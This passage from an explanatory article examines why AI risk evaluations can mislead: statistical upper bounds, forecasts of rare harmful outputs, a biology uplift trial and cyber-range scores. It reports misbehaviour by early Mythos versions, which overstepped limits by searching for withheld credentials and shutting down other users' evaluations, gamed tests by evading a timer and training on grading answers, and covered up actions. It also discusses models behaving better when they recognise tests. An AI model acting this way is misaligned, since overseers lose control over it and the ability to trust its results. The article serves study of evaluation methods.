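| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
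| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer could publish upper limits of 3%, 1% and 0.3% for three successive models simply by running more trials on each one. The tenfold decline would look like a fall in risk even if the true rate had stayed the same or risen.

Suppose the true event rate rose tenfold between two models, from 0.01% to 0.1%, and the developer ran 1,000 trials on each. The chance of seeing no events would be 90% for the first model and 37% for the second, so neither test would record an event about a third of the time. Both tests would then give the same upper limit of 0.3% on the event rate. With 10,000 trials per model, the developer would expect one event from the first and ten from the second, and the chance of seeing none from the second would be less than one in 20,000.

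The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. A developer learns much less about other requests from a thousand answers to the same 20 requests than from one answer to each of a thousand different requests.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

When a test produces no harmful answers, the count doesn't show which requests were more likely to produce one. One request may have a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a harmful answer and another a one-in-a-million chance, yet both will usually produce a refusal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated this chance, which they call the elicitation probability. For one specific harmful answer, they could calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, without the model having to produce the answer.

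They then studied how the worst request in a set gets worse as the set grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. For the most dangerous requests, they assume that

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that one request in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase. One request in 10,000 should then have a probability above about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a probability above about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 requests could thus warn of dangerous ones even if it produced no harmful answer.

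Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

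The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, though a model's answers may not predict its behavior in open-ended situations. In principle, a developer could use such forecasts to compare successive models that all showed no risky behavior in testing.

But the forecasts depend on strong assumptions. The ten highest probabilities have to be extreme enough to follow the formula, and chance affects which requests are among them. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Deployed models process billions of requests a day, so a forecast from 1,000 requests would have to extend at least six.

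The forecasts also assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Attackers can break that assumption by changing their requests when earlier ones fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) successfully forecast risk on unseen requests too, but it split one collection of 7,725 requests into a test set and a set that stood in for deployment. The deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set.

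Early versions of Mythos showed how test conditions can differ from real use. Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review before giving the model to its staff, and the review went well. Some early versions then searched for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user. Anthropic admits it hadn't known how large this risk was when it first deployed the model internally. It had difficulty reproducing, in automated tests, the long sessions on networked computers in which such behaviour occurred, so running more of these tests would probably not have revealed the problem.

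### A trial that found no significant difference

Some risk tests measure whether AI helps people do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants spent up to eight weeks on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to a group that could use both leading AI models and the internet or a group that could use only the internet.

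Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was so imprecise because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance would have required, by the usual approximation, more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. Repeating the trial at the same size with newer models could easily miss a large increase in the effect of AI.

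In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate is in the opposite direction from the main result, and its interval also includes 1, which would mean no effect. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and users.

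The intermediate steps were more informative because many more people reached them. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at many steps and must pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81–96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

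Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using AI. The models also gave many wrong answers on the cloning task, where participants needed exact DNA sequences and reagents, so better models could help more there.

### Partial progress on a 32-step attack

Gekker and colleagues recommend adding intermediate checkpoints, so that a model that fails only at the last step gets credit for the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test of this kind called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

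The table shows why the number of completed steps gives earlier warning than the number of finished attacks. It assumes that every step is equally hard and that the attack ends at the first failure:

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Attacks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97.5% | 21.7 | 44% |

The average number of steps more than doubles from the first row to the second. But a model in the second row would still have about a 70% chance of not finishing any of ten attacks, so a count of finished attacks would probably show no progress.

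The real results followed this pattern. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, more than any other model before Mythos Preview, although no model had yet finished the attack. Mythos Preview then averaged 22 steps and finished three of ten attempts. Anyone who looked only at finished attacks would have seen zeros and then a jump to 30%.

Real steps differ in difficulty, however, so a rise from 16 to 22 may not represent the same progress as a rise from 10 to 16. A model can also improve at many skills and still get stuck at the same step. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps form nine milestones, and a score based on milestones could show a different rate of progress from one based on steps.

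For some risks, partial progress matters. Gekker and colleagues point out that full success is the relevant measure if the danger is an AI system acting alone. If the danger is AI helping a human attacker, success at parts of the task may be enough, because the attacker can do the rest.

Anthropic used a similar approach in biology, asking people with doctorates in the field to write a full laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible mistakes that would guarantee failure. No participant produced a complete protocol, so a pass-or-fail score would have been zero with every model. The average number of fatal mistakes was 5.6 with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos.

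The rise from 5.6 to 6.6 mistakes shows how noisy such a series can be. The groups had only 10 to 12 people, and those using Opus 4.5 had four days for the task instead of three. Even 4.3 mistakes is well above the average of 1.8 that Anthropic would have considered notable. A perfect protocol would still be hard to carry out in a laboratory.

### AISI's caution about a faster trend

AISI also measures time horizons for hacking tasks, using an 80% chance of success. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says it is too early to tell whether they belong to a new, faster trend.

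Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The data therefore support a lower limit on the models' time horizons much better than an upper limit.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which is small compared with the budgets in its longer tests. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit also makes scores comparable over time, but it probably understates newer models' advantage over older ones, because newer models benefit most from larger budgets.

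The evidence that horizons had been growing quickly is stronger. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The simulated network attacks provide separate evidence. A newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the first version. It also finished a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

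### Why failure proves less than success

The results on Cooling Tower also show how quickly a negative result can become outdated, even without a new model release. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) quotes Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion that evaluations "can establish lower bounds on AI capabilities" but not upper ones. A model that genuinely completes an attack has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the ability or need a better prompt, harness or budget.

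When Anthropic tested how much its models could speed up a piece of code, Opus 4.6's best result was a 190-fold speedup with the standard harness and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Mythos reached 399-fold with the standard harness. Comparing the two models only in the standard harness would therefore underestimate what people could already do with the older model, Opus 4.6.

Statistical upper limits on a model's success rate apply only to the tested conditions. If a model fails all 100 tasks in a test, the upper limit is 3%, but a better harness could raise the success rate to 20% without any change in the model. Adding more tasks would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not show how the model performs with a better harness.

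Success can also mislead if the model cheats. In the training-speed test, Mythos moved the work into a part of the program that the timer didn't cover. In a forecasting task, it found the answers used for grading and trained on them. Anthropic excluded such attempts and had people check the highest scores. Without these steps, the scores would not have been valid lower bounds.

### When models recognise tests

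Tests of behaviour can also be misleading because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If newer models recognise more tests, misbehaviour in real use could become more common without any change in the test results.

Suppose that a model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests and misbehaves at a rate m the rest of the time, the test measures

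measured rate = (1 − r) · m

Three successive models could then produce these results:

| Tests recognised | Misbehaviour in real use | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 4% | 0.8% |

The measured rate stays flat while the real rate quadruples, but it would also be flat if neither recognition nor behaviour had changed. Both cases produce the same results, so running more of the same tests can't tell them apart. The tests could also overstate the real rate if a model took more risks because it thought nothing in them was real.

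To separate the explanations, researchers need to know how often models recognise tests. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so asking isn't enough. For Mythos, Anthropic also looked for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity and ran experiments that suppressed them. If misbehaviour rises when recognition is suppressed, the original test probably understated how often the model misbehaves, but the suppression could also affect the model in other ways.

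Another approach is to monitor real use, where the model has no test to recognise. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cases of early Mythos versions covering up their actions in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, and none for the final version. A true rate of one in a million would usually produce no cases in 100,000 sessions. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million sessions with no cases, and the monitoring would have to catch every case that occurred.

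### Capability and risk can move in different directions

How much harm a model causes depends on what it can do, but also on who has access to it, which safeguards they would have to get past, and how exposed the possible targets are. Even a perfect measurement of its capabilities would therefore not determine the harm. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills. Such a restriction can reduce the risk while test scores stay at 100%, and later opening access to everyone could raise the risk without changing the scores.

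Exposure matters for accidents as well as misuse. Suppose harmful mistakes fall from one in 10,000 sessions to one in 20,000, while use grows from one million sessions to ten million. The number of mistakes then rises from 100 to 500. Anthropic makes a similar point about Mythos, which it considers its best-aligned model and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk so far. Mythos misbehaves less often than earlier models, but its failures can do more damage, and people give it more freedom because it is more capable.

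Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance whether a test should measure the total risk from a model, the increase over what people could already do, or the risk that remains if its safeguards hold. The biology trial measured the increase, because it compared AI with the internet. It used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so it could not show how much those filters would reduce the risk.

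The targets in a test may also be easier than real ones. AISI's simulated attacks run on small, undefended networks and begin after the attacker has gained access. AISI says its results don't show how well the models would do against defended systems.

A lack of disasters doesn't show a lack of capability either. According to Epoch AI, people who doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos also pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.5 didn't lead to a catastrophe. But with no other information, one launch without a catastrophe rules out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above 95% per launch.
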